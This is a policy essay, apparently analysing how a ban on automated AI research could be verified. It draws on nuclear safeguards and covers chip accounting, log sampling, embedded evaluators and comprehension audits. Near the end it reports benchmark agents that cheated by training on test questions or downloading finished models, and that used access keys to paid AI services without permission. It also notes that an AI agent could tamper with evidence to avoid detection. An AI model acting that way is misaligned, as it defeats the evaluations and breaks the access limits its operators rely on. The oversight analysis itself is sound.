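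The plan failed mainly because the United States and the Soviet Union did not trust each other. Bernard Baruch, the American negotiator, presented a version to the United Nations in June 1946 that added punishments no country could veto. The United States would keep its bombs until the controls were working, while the Soviet Union would have to open its territory to surveys and give up its own programme. The Soviet Union wanted the bombs destroyed first and the controls settled later. It blocked the plan in the Security Council, so international ownership was never tried. The Soviet Union tested its own bomb in 1949.

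### A right to the precursor

The Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), which came into force in 1970, bans nuclear weapons for most countries but leaves their precursor, nuclear material, legal. Article II commits countries without nuclear weapons not to make or acquire them (UN Office for Disarmament Affairs, *Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT)*). Article III commits those countries to accept safeguards, which are accounting and inspections that the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) uses to check that nobody diverts nuclear material to weapons.

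Article IV of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty recognises an "inalienable right" to develop nuclear energy for peaceful purposes. Iran Daily, an Iranian newspaper, stresses that phrase. The treaty never mentions enrichment, but Iran reads the right as including it. American governments have often disputed this reading. In practice, though, a country may enrich uranium to any level as long as it declares the work, accepts inspection and does not make a bomb.

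The rules are much looser for the five countries the treaty recognises as nuclear powers: the United States, Russia, China, Britain and France. According to Nuclear Engineering International's *Safeguards strengthened across 190 states in 2024*, the IAEA inspects only selected facilities in these countries, under voluntary agreements. The United States and China are also the two leading AI powers, so an AI treaty that copied this arrangement would be weakest in the countries that produce most frontier models.

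### How inspectors account for uranium

Safeguards begin with a declaration. A country tells the IAEA what nuclear material it has and where, and gives it the designs of its plants. Inspectors then check the material much as an auditor checks a warehouse:

material unaccounted for = opening stock + receipts − shipments − closing stock

If a plant starts the year with 1,000 kg of uranium, receives 5,000 kg, ships 5,200 kg and ends with 790 kg, 10 kg is unaccounted for. It may be stuck in the pipes, a measurement may be wrong, or someone may have taken it.

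The IAEA judges how much missing material matters using the "significant quantity", roughly the amount from which it cannot rule out that someone could make a bomb. The James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *The IAEA's "Significant Quantity"* gives the values as 8 kg of plutonium, 25 kg of uranium-235 in highly enriched uranium (enriched to at least 20%), or 75 kg of uranium-235 in uranium enriched to less than 20%. These amounts allow for losses in manufacturing, so a skilled bomb-maker may need less; the Nagasaki bomb contained about 6 kg of plutonium.

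Accounting works less well at large plants. If a plant extracts 8,000 kg of plutonium from used fuel each year and its measurements are off by 1%, the error is 80 kg, or ten significant quantities. The IAEA therefore also uses cameras and seals, which can show that someone has moved material even when the measurements are too imprecise to detect a loss.

Inspectors also have to detect a diversion in time. The Nonproliferation Policy Education Center's *Adequacy of IAEA's Safeguards for Achieving Timely Detection* says the IAEA cautiously assumes that a country diverting material has already built its secret workshops, tested the process and finished every non-nuclear part of the bomb. The time allowed for detection should therefore roughly match the time needed to turn the material into a weapon. The agency aims to detect a diversion of fresh plutonium or highly enriched uranium within about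 a month, and of low-enriched uranium within about a year.

This system checks what a country has declared. After the 1991 Gulf War, inspectors learned that Iraq had been running a secret weapons programme, partly at a site they regularly visited. The IAEA responded in 1997 with the Additional Protocol, a voluntary agreement that gives inspectors wider access at short notice and lets them wipe surfaces for traces of undeclared uranium. Countries that sign must also report more of their nuclear industry, including the manufacture of centrifuges, the spinning machines that enrich uranium.

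The protocol also requires reports on some research that uses no nuclear material, such as the development of a new enrichment process. This is the closest that nuclear safeguards come to controlling research, though the protocol does not ban the research. Theoretical and basic research is exempt.

### Most of the work comes early

Most of the work of enriching uranium for a bomb is already done by the time it becomes reactor fuel, even though reactor fuel is 4.5% uranium-235 and bomb material is 90%. Out of 1,000 atoms of natural uranium, about seven are uranium-235. A plant has to remove roughly 844 of the other atoms to reach 4.5%, and only about 148 more to reach 90%.

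Engineers measure the effort in separative work units. Suppose a plant splits an amount *F* of feed into an amount *P* of product and an amount *W* of waste. If *x* is the fraction of uranium-235 in each, the work is

*P* × *V*(product) + *W* × *V*(waste) − *F* × *V*(feed)

where *V*(*x*) = (2*x* − 1) × ln(*x* / (1 − *x*)), and each amount is in kilograms. To make 1 kg of 90% uranium with waste at 0.3%, a plant needs 218.2 kg of natural uranium and leaves 217.2 kg of waste. *V* is 1.758 for the product, 5.771 for the waste and 4.869 for the feed, so the work comes to about 193 units.

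One significant quantity is about 28 kg of 90% enriched uranium, which takes about 5,360 units of enrichment work to produce. The table shows how much of that work remains at each stage if the waste stays at 0.3% uranium-235 throughout.

| Enrichment | Uranium needed for one significant quantity | Work still to do (units) | Share of work done |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7% (natural) | 6,060 kg | 5,360 | 0% |
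| 3.67% | 740 kg | 1,920 | 64% |
| 4.5% | 590 kg | 1,660 | 69% |
| 20% | 127 kg | 510 | 90% |
| 60% | 42 kg | 130 | 98% |
| 90% | 28 kg | 0 | 100% |

A country with a large stock of ordinary reactor fuel has legally done about two-thirds of the enrichment work needed to reach weapons grade. If governments want enough warning to respond, they have to limit enrichment long before that point.

### Three attempts to restrict enrichment itself

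In early 2004, A. Q. Khan, a Pakistani engineer, was exposed for selling centrifuge technology to Iran, Libya and North Korea. That February, President George W. Bush proposed to stop enrichment from spreading by having the countries that export nuclear equipment refuse to sell enrichment technology to any country that did not already have a full-scale working plant. This would have permanently divided the world into countries that could enrich and countries that could not. Canada, which mines a lot of uranium and might have wanted to enrich it one day, was among those that objected. In 2011 the exporters settled for conditions that buyers must meet, such as NPT membership.

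In a 2009 agreement that gave it access to American nuclear technology, the United Arab Emirates accepted a complete ban on enriching uranium on its territory or extracting plutonium from used fuel. It had no enrichment industry to lose, and it could buy fuel abroad for the reactors it wanted. Even so, it got the United States to promise that no other country in the Middle East would receive better terms.

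Iran already had thousands of centrifuges, so its 2015 agreement with six world powers limited enrichment rather than banning it. The agreement capped enrichment at 3.67%, restricted the stock of enriched uranium to 300 kg (measured as the gas that centrifuges use), and let Iran enrich with just over 5,000 of its oldest centrifuges. Each did at most about one unit of separative work a year. Producing a significant quantity, enough for a bomb, from natural uranium takes about 5,360 units, so Iran would have needed about a year. Starting from uranium enriched to 60%, the same machines would need about nine days, ignoring the time to set them up.

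The United States left the agreement in 2018, and Iran later began enriching uranium to 60%. By June 2025, Iran had about 440 kg at that level, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *UN nuclear watchdog urges Iran to take ‘steps’ towards inspections*. That is enough for ten bombs by the IAEA's measure.

Inspectors knew these figures because they were visiting Iranian sites almost every day, according to The Business Times' *Iran extends shutout of nuclear work with US war deadlocked*. Those visits ended when Israel and the United States bombed Iran's nuclear sites in June 2025. Al-Monitor's *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026) reports that Iran declared a new enrichment plant at Isfahan on 12 June and that inspectors planned to visit it the next day. The bombing began on the day of the planned visit. In November 2026 the IAEA still did not know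 exactly where the plant was or whether it contained any uranium.

Iran is now formally under a much stricter rule than in 2015, but nobody can check whether it is complying. In September 2025 the UN Security Council reinstated resolutions that require Iran to suspend all enrichment, according to the UK government's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement in Iran* (2026), a joint statement with France, Germany and the United States. By mid-November 2026, inspectors had returned only to the Bushehr power plant, for a few days in September. The IAEA could not conclude that Iran had kept its declared nuclear material out of weapons, though this does not show that Iran has diverted any.

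Iran's nuclear chief, Mohammad Eslami, said on 29 November that the IAEA could not demand inspections while refusing to condemn attacks on the sites, according to The Times of Israel's *Iran says UN watchdog cannot demand inspections without condemning strikes* (2026). Before the attacks, inspectors had accurately reported what Iran was making, but governments failed to agree on what to do about it.

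### Can chips play the part of uranium?

Some supporters of AI treaties want an AI equivalent of the International Atomic Energy Agency. Miotti reports that António Guterres, the UN Secretary-General, backed an AI agency modelled on it. Miotti's own draft treaty uses the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty as one of its models. Mauricio Baker, who studied nuclear arms control for lessons about AI, concluded in 2023 that, with enough preparation, verifying limits on large-scale AI development need not be harder than what governments had already managed with nuclear weapons. His argument was mainly about development that needs thousands of specialised chips.

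Chips are the best match for nuclear material because they are physical objects and few companies can make the most advanced ones. The draft treaty in *If Anyone Builds It* would give countries 120 days to find every cluster of AI chips more powerful than 16 H100s and move it to a declared facility. Countries might also have to document every transfer of chips. Inspectors could then account for chips as they do for uranium, by adding those a country makes or buys and subtracting those it exports or scraps.

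But inspectors would learn much less from counting chips than they do from sampling uranium. They can measure a sample's enrichment and see how close it is to weapons grade. A chip keeps no such trace of the work it has done, so inspectors would need some way to monitor the computing itself.

The AI equivalent of a significant quantity, such as the treaty drafts' cap of 10²⁴ FLOP, would also have to keep falling as methods improve. The IAEA has been able to use its figure of 8 kg of plutonium for decades because the physics of plutonium does not change. Advances in AI methods would be like discovering how to make bombs with less and less plutonium, until the amount was too small to track.

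Timely detection would be harder too. A data centre with 50,000 H100s could complete a 10²⁴ FLOP run in about 15 hours, so monthly inspections would be too infrequent to catch it in time. Automated research would probably take longer to produce something dangerous, but nobody knows how long, whereas the IAEA can estimate how long it takes to shape uranium into a bomb.

A country with a stock of reactor fuel has already done most of the enrichment work needed for a bomb. Coding agents are legal to sell and already have many of the skills that automated AI research requires, so their developers may be in a similar position. If so, a ban on only fully autonomous research would give little warning, much as a ban on only 90% enriched uranium would. Combined limits like those in the 2015 Iran agreement would give more. For AI, these might restrict how many chips a developer has, how large its models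 are and how much computing power its agents may use for experiments. But the Iran negotiators could calculate how much warning each limit would give, and nobody can yet do that for AI.

### Research has no mass

Yasmin Afina and Patricia Lewis of Chatham House, a London think tank, argued in 2023 that the nuclear model of governance would not work for AI. The strongest reason to agree with them is that inspectors can't track knowledge the way they track nuclear material. If a worker steals 10 kg of uranium, the plant's accounts no longer balance. But a worker can copy a training method or a model's parameters without removing the original, and an AI agent that discovers a better method produces no material for an inspector to weigh.

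Scher and colleagues seem to accept this, since their agreement would track chips physically but rely on legal prohibitions, interviews and whistleblowers for research. The nuclear precedent therefore supports only part of their plan. It also gives little support to banning research that people do without AI, since the Additional Protocol does not cover basic research.

AI agents need chips, so a treaty could control automated research more easily than human research, by accounting for the chips and limiting the computing time spent on AI research. A small group with a few good ideas and few chips would still evade these controls, as would a company that ran research agents on chips it had declared for another use.

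Commercial enrichment is also a much smaller and more concentrated business than AI. Four companies do nearly all of it, and most countries with nuclear power buy their fuel from abroad. Universities, start-ups and large companies all do AI research, and automated research is becoming central to how the leading developers compete. A ban would therefore affect far more people than the limits on enrichment do, and some of the world's most valuable companies would have a strong reason to oppose it.

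A country with no frontier developer might accept a bargain like the United Arab Emirates' and give up automated AI research in exchange for guaranteed access to other countries' models. But the Emirates could give up uranium enrichment because other countries kept doing it. For a ban to prevent superintelligence, the countries that supply the models, including the United States and China, would have to stop automated AI research too. They could keep selling their existing models, but customers would wait longer for better ones.

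The Acheson-Lilienthal advisers would probably also have objected that, under a ban that leaves ordinary AI use alone, the forbidden research would run in the same data centres as lawful work. Inspectors would have to spot the misuse of a lawful operation, which the advisers wanted to avoid. An international agency could instead own all the large clusters of AI chips, making any other large cluster illegal whatever it was used for. Miotti's proposed agency partly resembles this, since it would do its own research on powerful AI as well as enforce the treaty. That might keep its inspectors up to date, but it would also put dangerous research inside the body meant to prevent it. Full international ownership would be far harder to negotiate now than in 1946, when the advisers wanted to take over an industry that barely existed.

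An AI treaty may also need a better record than the NPT's. The annotations from If Anyone Builds It credit the NPT with keeping the number of nuclear-armed countries low, but point out that India, Pakistan and Israel never joined and built bombs, and that North Korea joined, left and built them too. Four failures in more than fifty years is a good result for nuclear weapons, because the world has survived them. Even one failure would be too many for an AI treaty if a single superintelligence could destroy humanity, as the treaty's drafters believe.

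Iran's experience could make other countries less willing to accept inspections. The Business Times reports that military action followed IAEA findings twice in 18 months, and that Iran accuses Israel and the United States of using the inspectors' legal authority as cover for attacks. Scher and colleagues' proposed agreement would also let its members disrupt a dangerous AI project when pressure such as sanctions was not enough. A government asked to declare its data centres would have to consider that its enemies could use the list to choose targets.

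## How could inspectors see who or what is doing the research?

From the outside, an AI agent doing research can look like a chatbot answering a customer. Both are inference (running a trained model to get an output), and both can use the same model on the same chips. The agent's experiments are easier to spot because most of them train a model, but a training run looks the same whether an agent or an engineer thought of it. Inspectors would therefore need to see inside the company to enforce a ban on automated AI research.

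Inspectors would also need to test models before they are finished. Companies use their most capable models internally before releasing them, and some recent serious incidents involved unreleased models, according to *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield, 2026). Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that testing only a model's final version could not have caught problems like the Hugging Face attack, which arose much earlier in development. A company might also keep a model for its own research and never release it.

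The combined clause would limit a company to 10²³ FLOP a month for training experiments that AI proposed or chose. About 100 H100 chips can do that much work in a month, so at a company with 100,000 of them, inspectors would be looking for something that takes up a thousandth of the cluster.

### Declaring what the chips are for

The simplest method is to make the company report how it uses its chips. Its report for one month might look like this:

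| Purpose | Chips |
|---|---|
| Serving customers | 55,000 |
| Training the next frontier model | 25,000 |
| Experiments | 12,000 |
| AI agents working for the company's own staff | 6,000 |
| Spare or under repair | 2,000 |

A government could require such reports soon, and auditors could check parts of them against other records. If customers' recorded use accounted for only 40,000 of the 55,000 chips, the company would have to explain the other 15,000, perhaps as spare capacity for peak hours.

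But the report wouldn't show whether the company had broken the law. The company declares 12,000 chips for experiments of all kinds, and it breaks the limit if AI proposed the experiments running on 1% of those chips. An honest accounting error could also be larger than the limit, since 1% of the cluster is 1,000 chips.

### Measuring what the chips do

Devices in the data centre could check the report independently. Under the agreement Scher and colleagues propose, monitoring starts by establishing whether chips are training a new model or running an existing one. Thousands of chips must constantly exchange results to train a large model, while answering separate customers requires much less traffic between groups of chips. A sensor on the network could therefore recognise a large training run without recording the data or the code. Scher and colleagues also want tamper-resistant mechanisms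 on the chips, but countries would still have to develop them, and inspectors would at first need continuing physical access to the chips.

In the example, sensors could probably confirm that about 25,000 chips were training one large model. They would be less reliable at identifying the experiments, which are many small runs, each using a few chips and producing little traffic. They also couldn't distinguish the 6,000 chips running the company's agents from the 55,000 serving customers. Reinforcement learning is even harder to classify, because the model spends much of its training time attempting problems, which is inference.

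A law could make research agents easier to find by requiring a company to run them on separate chips that record everything they do, and by denying every other agent access to the company's training code. If an inspector found an agent on any other chips with access to that code, the access alone would break the law, so the inspector wouldn't have to work out what the agent was doing. The Acheson-Lilienthal Report proposed this kind of rule for uranium. But the company could no longer move chips freely between customers and research as demand changed.

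### Reading the logs

To learn who proposed an experiment, inspectors need records of the research itself. Agents usually leave transcripts of their work, and a code repository stores every change with its date and author. With access to both, an inspector could often follow an experiment from the first suggestion to the result.

Nobody could read everything, so inspectors would take samples. If a share *f* of the experiments came from AI and inspectors checked *n* of them at random, the chance of finding at least one is

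1 − (1 − *f*)ⁿ

If AI proposed 1% of a company's experiments, a sample of 300 would have a 95% chance of including at least one of these. Checking 300 experiments at an hour each would take one person nearly two months. Finding one AI-proposed experiment wouldn't prove a violation, because the law allows some. Inspectors would need a sample of roughly 10,000 to distinguish a company slightly over the limit, at 1%, from one slightly under it, at 0.7%.

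Inspectors would probably hand much of the reading to AI, as the investigators of the Hugging Face attack did. According to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026), two METR staff members and a researcher from another non-profit had six days on site at OpenAI. They had so much material that they delegated a lot of the analysis to AI agents, which their report described as having "significantly worse judgment and reliability than human researchers". One of the three investigators, Ryan Greenblatt, wrote that the agents' analysis often left out key details or was wrong or overconfident. A regulator would have more than six days, but it would also have far more to read.

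The records can also be incomplete. Bodkin and colleagues examined public code from 224 organisations that develop AI, and by mid-2026 they found traces of AI in only 17% of the changes programmers submitted. They treat this as a minimum, because a programmer can use AI without leaving a trace, and leading developers report far higher shares. A law that relies on logs would therefore have to require companies to record AI use automatically, including on engineers' own computers.

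A company or AI agent trying to avoid detection could tamper with the evidence behind any single method, so inspectors would need several methods that rely on different records.

### Embedded evaluators

An embedded evaluator is an outside inspector who works inside an AI company with access to its internal data. A small team of them could pick one of the month's experiments, read the code and ask the engineer why they ran it. If the answer seemed odd, the team could look at the experiments run before and after it. Inspectors couldn't follow up like this if they had only sensor data or a monthly report.

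In September 2026, Dario Amodei pledged to bring such evaluators into Anthropic, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised to do the same, with "employee-like access". By late November, Anthropic had largely done this for one evaluator, while OpenAI had agreed to something narrower.

On 15 October 2026, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* that it had started giving METR employee-like access. CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* reports that six METR employees have company hardware, office space and roughly the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's own risk assessors. Anthropic can't veto METR's findings on risks, incidents and Anthropic's practices. It can require narrow redactions, but METR may publicly question them without revealing the redacted material. METR had much less access in 2025, when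 it reviewed an Anthropic risk report using internal documents the company shared, written answers to questions and interviews with key employees.

Anthropic does not let METR see the architecture of its models, customer data, or legally privileged information. These limits may be acceptable for a general risk assessment, but an inspector enforcing a research ban would need to see the architecture, because a better network design is one of the discoveries the ban is meant to control.

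On 16 November, in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, OpenAI announced that it had signed agreements with four organisations. METR, Apollo Research and Transluce evaluate AI for safety risks, and Goodfire studies what happens inside neural networks. According to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, the assessors can receive unreleased versions of models, source code, training data and monitoring systems, depending on what each assessment needs. The table gives the terms at both companies.

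| Evaluator | Task | Main limits |
|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Assess risks | No access to model architecture |
| SecureBio at Anthropic | Review the part of a risk report on chemical and biological weapons | Narrow access; needs approval to publish |
| Accenture at Anthropic | Test models and how they behave | Early stage; Anthropic pays for the work |
| METR at OpenAI | Look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement-learning run | Covers one run, with access that OpenAI has agreed to |
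| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Check whether models work against their developers | Six people for four months; mostly pre-approved staff |
| Transluce at OpenAI | Review OpenAI's own tests of model behaviour | Six weeks from early December; may publish nothing on models used only internally |
| Goodfire at OpenAI | Monitor and debug training runs | Reports mainly to OpenAI's researchers |

Transluce says in *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* that its access is "not comparable" to an employee's. OpenAI decides whether to grant Transluce's requests for more access, though Transluce will publish what it asked for and what OpenAI refused. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety research group Nightingale, says in Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that none of the assessors can read OpenAI's internal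 Slack messages. OpenAI replied that no standards for embedded evaluations exist yet and that it expects to deepen its relationships with the assessors over time.

Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the programme because OpenAI started it voluntarily, but concludes that it doesn't meet Altman's pledge. That seems right. OpenAI may well improve on these terms, since it and Transluce plan to follow the pilot with a broader assessment in early 2027.

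None of OpenAI's four assessments covers how much of the research AI does. METR's estimate of the acceleration at Anthropic did, but it came from a separate project that began before the September pledge, according to a statement by Sam McCandlish that ETV Bharat reproduces. Inspectors enforcing a ban would need a different brief and more access than most of today's evaluators have.

Inspectors would also need more independence. Anthropic says that evaluators shouldn't hold equity in a company they evaluate or depend on it financially. But Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reports that Anthropic will fund Accenture's work directly and that the two already run a joint business group. A group of evaluators argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators shouldn't have other significant business with the companies they assess. A regulator could appoint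 the inspectors and pay them from a levy on all developers, so that no company could choose its own inspectors.

The law would have to spell out what inspectors may see. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI calls for "appropriate" access without defining it, as Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) note in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations*. The meaning of "employee-like" has also been disputed, so a useful law would list the systems, including the chip scheduler, code repositories, agent transcripts and staff messages.

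### Asking the people who work there

Inspectors can learn some things only by talking to employees. If an engineer always picks the agent's first suggestion, the log will show that a person chose the experiment, and only the engineer or a colleague can explain that the agent was in effect choosing. Von Arx says that talking to employees helps outside researchers find their blind spots.

Interviews only work if inspectors can speak to anyone in private and staff are safe from punishment. METR proposed in October that developers allow private interviews. OpenAI's terms for Apollo Research are more restrictive. If an employee whom OpenAI hasn't approved approaches Apollo, the evaluators have to involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. According to Mowshowitz, Apollo also can't publish what it learns from employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently.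 If OpenAI declines to confirm something, Apollo may say that it declined.

A dispute at OpenAI in October shows why protecting whistleblowers matters. OpenAI dismissed three employees, saying they had broken its rules on sensitive information. Two of them, Mikita Balesni and Tomek Korbak, believe they lost their jobs over how they communicated with outside evaluators, according to Formosa Deportiva's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026). OpenAI disputes this, and outsiders can't tell who is right. Balesni wrote that former colleagues were afraid to speak and worried the company would search their phones. If they were, the dismissals may discourage whistleblowers regardless of why OpenAI made them.

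A law could protect whistleblowers by making it illegal to dismiss someone for talking to an inspector, and by letting staff hand over company documents without breaking their contracts. This would need no new technology, so a government could do it before any of the measuring devices are ready. But whistleblowers become less useful as automation advances, because fewer people witness the research. A secret project that would otherwise need 200 researchers might need only five people if agents ran it.

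### Article IX of the MIRI treaty

MIRI's draft treaty restricts research by people as well as by AI, so its methods for checking compliance focus on people. *Article IX*, from If Anyone Builds It, requires a domestic agency in each country to keep in touch with researchers who work close to Restricted Research, tell them where the boundary is, and punish violations severely enough to deter them. The agency must also set up a secure way to report accidental discoveries and pass those reports to the treaty's Research Controls division.

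That last duty gives companies a lawful way to report and contain accidental discoveries, which a simple ban lacks. For example, an agent repairing crashed training jobs might stumble on a faster way to train models. Under a simple ban, an honest company would have a reason to keep that discovery quiet.

The Research Controls division would also develop international checks. Article IX suggests three: interviewing people who have done Restricted Research or now work in a nearby field, monitoring their jobs and whereabouts, and placing auditors in high-risk organisations. The company with 100,000 chips would almost certainly get auditors, since the article lists former AI research organisations as an example of high-risk organisations.

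Tracking the most skilled researchers may be practical, because there may be few enough of them for intelligence agencies to follow. The notes to the treaty cite a 2025 interview in which David Luan, then the head of an Amazon AI laboratory, said he would trust fewer than 150 people with a huge computing budget to develop a frontier model.

But Restricted Research covers far more than leading a frontier project, so the list could grow to many thousands of people, most of whom would have done nothing wrong. Having a government monitor where they live and work would be a serious intrusion. A gentler precedent in the notes is the International Science and Technology Center, which grew out of an American programme to secure Soviet weapons and gave former weapons scientists civilian work.

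Article IX would help least with automated research. AI agents have no jobs or addresses to monitor, and they could let people outside the small group of experts do work that now requires an expert. Inspectors would have to rely on the auditors and on the treaty's separate monitoring of chips.

### Testing whether people still understand the work

Many proposals would allow automated research as long as people approve it, but an engineer can click "approve all" without understanding the research. Bodkin and colleagues propose testing whether the people in charge understand what they approved. In a "comprehension audit", staff would have to explain a piece of research to an independent examiner, much as a doctoral student defends a thesis.

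Such a test might be needed because, by Anthropic's figures, AI did at least large portions of the task in over 90% of the company's research and development work by August 2026. Programmers of public AI projects also seem to have less time to check each other's work. Between early 2024 and mid-2026, the median regular contributor's output of code rose by 183%. Over the same period, human reviewers' comments per line fell to 36% of their earlier level for changes with traces of AI, and to 46% for other changes. Each line now gets less scrutiny, which Bodkin and colleagues take as a sign of reduced attention. The drop is also roughly what would happen if reviewers commented as much as before on nearly three times as much code.

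The auditors know the company's systems and can follow its code and experiments. They choose a contribution, such as a change to the training recipe or a finished experiment with its conclusions, and prepare questions without warning the team. The team gets short notice of a meeting of perhaps 90 minutes. Team members may use AI to find and display their work but not to analyse it or produce answers. The auditors ask what the work does, why the team designed it that way and how it can fail. The audit tests what people understood when they approved the work, so anything learned afterwards doesn't count.

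To pass, the team must adequately answer every question about the design, the code and the process, though any member may answer. Someone must also show that they gave proper thought to the findings and the analysis of results. Nobody has to explain why a neural network behaves as it does, since often no one in the field knows. A team with a gap in a minor area can pass conditionally, with a deadline for fixing it. A team fails if it has one critical gap or a pattern of weak answers about an important part.

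After a failure, the company must stop releasing anything that depends on the work, even for internal use, until the team can show that it understands the work. A department that fails repeatedly can lose its authority to release systems and have to withdraw earlier releases. The team may appeal to a review board, but the restrictions usually stay in place during the appeal. Individuals aren't supposed to face punishment, because fear would encourage them to hide what they don't know.

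The sampling formula from the log review also gives the number of audits needed. If people fail to understand a quarter of the contributions, 17 random audits have a 99% chance of finding at least one such case. If they fail to understand only 5%, the same chance requires 90 audits. Bodkin and colleagues therefore suggest that auditors choose some cases by warning signs, such as unusually little human review.

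Comprehension audits wouldn't enforce a ban on automated research, because a team can pass one even if AI did all the work. But they would make a requirement for human approval much stronger, because research could then grow only as fast as the number of people able to follow it. Suppose a company's agents run 200 experiments a day and a person needs an hour to understand each one. The company would need 25 people doing nothing else for eight hours a day. If the agents ran ten times as many experiments, it would need 250.

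Nobody has tried the audits at a frontier company, and Bodkin and colleagues say the grading rules are immature. They propose starting with a pilot in which failure has no binding consequences. They also warn that few organisations have the expertise to conduct audits, and that most of these depend on AI companies for access, so they may be unwilling to fail a team. Secret projects could also escape the audits, although frontier research needs so much computing power that the rest of the company would probably notice.

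### When proof of compliance helps rivals

Evidence that a company obeyed the law may contain its most valuable discoveries. A log that proves an engineer devised an experiment also describes the experiment and its result. CNA reports that both Anthropic and OpenAI sought significant control over what outside reviewers could publish. It also reports that one source of disputes was information that reviewers need to judge risk but companies regard as crucial intellectual property.

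If a regulator published the kind of evidence that Anthropic redacted from METR's report, other developers could use it to speed up the research that the ban was meant to slow. This problem is real, though companies have commercial reasons to overstate it.

The obvious solution is to let inspectors see everything but publish only their conclusions. Transluce's arrangement with OpenAI partly works this way, since OpenAI can ask for redactions in the public report but the full version goes to a safety committee on the board of the OpenAI Foundation. Under a ban, the full version would have to go to someone outside the company, such as a regulator or a court. The public would then have to trust the inspectors. METR complained that Anthropic's redactions made readers rely on METR's judgement more than it considered ideal.

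Secrets would be harder to keep under a treaty. Under Article IX, the results of checks go to the treaty's Executive Council, with as much sensitive information as possible kept confidential. In the version by Scher and colleagues, the council's first members are the United States and China, so a report on an American company would reach the Chinese government. Scher and colleagues list leaks of sensitive information among the risks of their plan.

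Inspectors could also become targets for thieves. METR disclosed two security incidents in 2026. In one, attackers stole a key that gave access to public AI models, and in the other, they systematically probed its publicly accessible systems. METR believes they got no sensitive information. An inspectorate that held the research logs of every frontier developer would attract much more capable attackers. It could reduce the risk by reading logs only on the companies' premises. It could also rely more on sensors that report only totals, but totals can't show who proposed an experiment.

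## Could a ban reach open-source developers and universities?

Inspectors can work inside a handful of frontier companies, but not in every university department, start-up and home. A ban could still reach the companies that train the strongest open-weight models (models whose trained parameters anyone can download and run), because that training takes thousands of chips. It would be hard to enforce against a student who runs a research agent on one rented chip overnight. How much that matters depends on whether discoveries made on small models also improve large ones, and the evidence is mixed.

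### How far behind are open models?

In May 2026, Epoch AI found that since January the best open-weight models had trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months, or 8 points on its capabilities index. Eight points is about the gap between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5.

The lag is longer for some skills. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, a running list of its findings, puts it at six to seven months for cyber skills in October 2026. *How far behind are open models*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, compares public tests with private ones and concludes that the public ones understate the lag by almost a factor of two. It also notes that the private results may exaggerate the lag, because some outside services run the open models badly. Four to eight months seems a fair range for the lag.

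Even if open models trail closed ones by eight months, that is short compared with the time it takes to pass a law. If a closed model learned to do AI research by itself, anyone with enough chips could probably download and run a similar one within a year. Open models are already useful for the programming that AI research involves. *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan et al., 2026) judged the open models GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3 capable of many of the coding and agent tasks that had earned Anthropic its revenue.

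Companies, not hobbyists, train the largest open models. Epoch AI estimates that the Chinese company Moonshot used 5.8 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train Kimi K2.5, released in January 2026. That is roughly what 2,000 H100 chips can do in three months, and nearly six times the cap in MIRI's draft treaty. Such a cap would therefore block future Kimi models as well as future GPT models, provided each developer's government enforced it.

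### Self-improvement on a small budget

ICLR, one of the main machine-learning conferences, held a workshop on recursive self-improvement in Rio de Janeiro in April 2026. The workshop's organisers came from universities and from companies including ByteDance, Tencent and Meta. ICLR's *Accepted Papers* lists 110 papers, but many use the term loosely. Some improve an agent's memory or prompts, and others concern robots or recommendation systems, so a ban on automated training experiments would cover only part of this research.

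The work closest to what supporters of a ban fear is cheap. In *PostTrainBench*, Rank, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2026) gave an agent a small model, one H100 chip and ten hours to train the model for a particular test, such as one in mathematics or medical advice. The chip time costs at most about $30. In March 2026, the best agent averaged 23%, compared with 7.5% for the models before this training and 51% for the versions released by their developers.

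Those developers had used thousands of chip hours, but they were training models for general use, while each agent had to do well on only one test. Some agents also cheated by training on the test questions or downloading a finished model. Others found access keys to paid AI services and used them without permission.

By November, a system built on an open-weight model had beaten leading agents built on closed ones, though it was still well short of the developers' 51%. *TrainExplorer* (2026), from Chinese universities and Alibaba, reached 39% using the open-weight GLM-5.2, while OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol reached 36% in the company's own coding tool. GLM-5.2 scored only 32% in an ordinary coding tool, so the system around the model made up for its weakness. In that system, one agent picks candidate methods from a library of more than 300 papers, and others then change one part of the training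 at a time to see which change helped.

In *RSI-Prime*, Zheng, Ye and colleagues (2026) improved the model itself. They trained GLM-5.3 on records of 350 earlier training experiments, leaving out the steps where the agent had made bad decisions. Its score on six of these tests rose from 37% to 48%. So a university-led team made a model better at training models, though the team used it to train other models and not its own successor.

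The largest of these experiments is the one Live Science described, on a 30-billion-parameter model. In *A-Evolve-Training*, Shi, He and colleagues (2026) ran it for several weeks on clusters of H200 chips at Amazon. In each round, eight agents tried different changes to the training, and another agent used the results to plan the next round. The model's score in a public reasoning competition rose from 0.80 to 0.86, which placed it eighth out of about 4,000. The best human entry scored 0.87.

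The planning agent also noticed that the model's score on the system's internal test jumped to 0.93 in the third round while its competition score barely moved. A human researcher might have missed this, but the agent stopped trying to raise the internal score.

Digital biology professor Peter Bentley told Live Science that the idea of AI generating better and better AIs by itself is "nonsense", partly because the process depends on human expertise and hardware. The Amazon experiment partly supports him, since people had built and checked the training code that every round started from. But the agents ran all four rounds without human help, which would count as automated AI research under most definitions.

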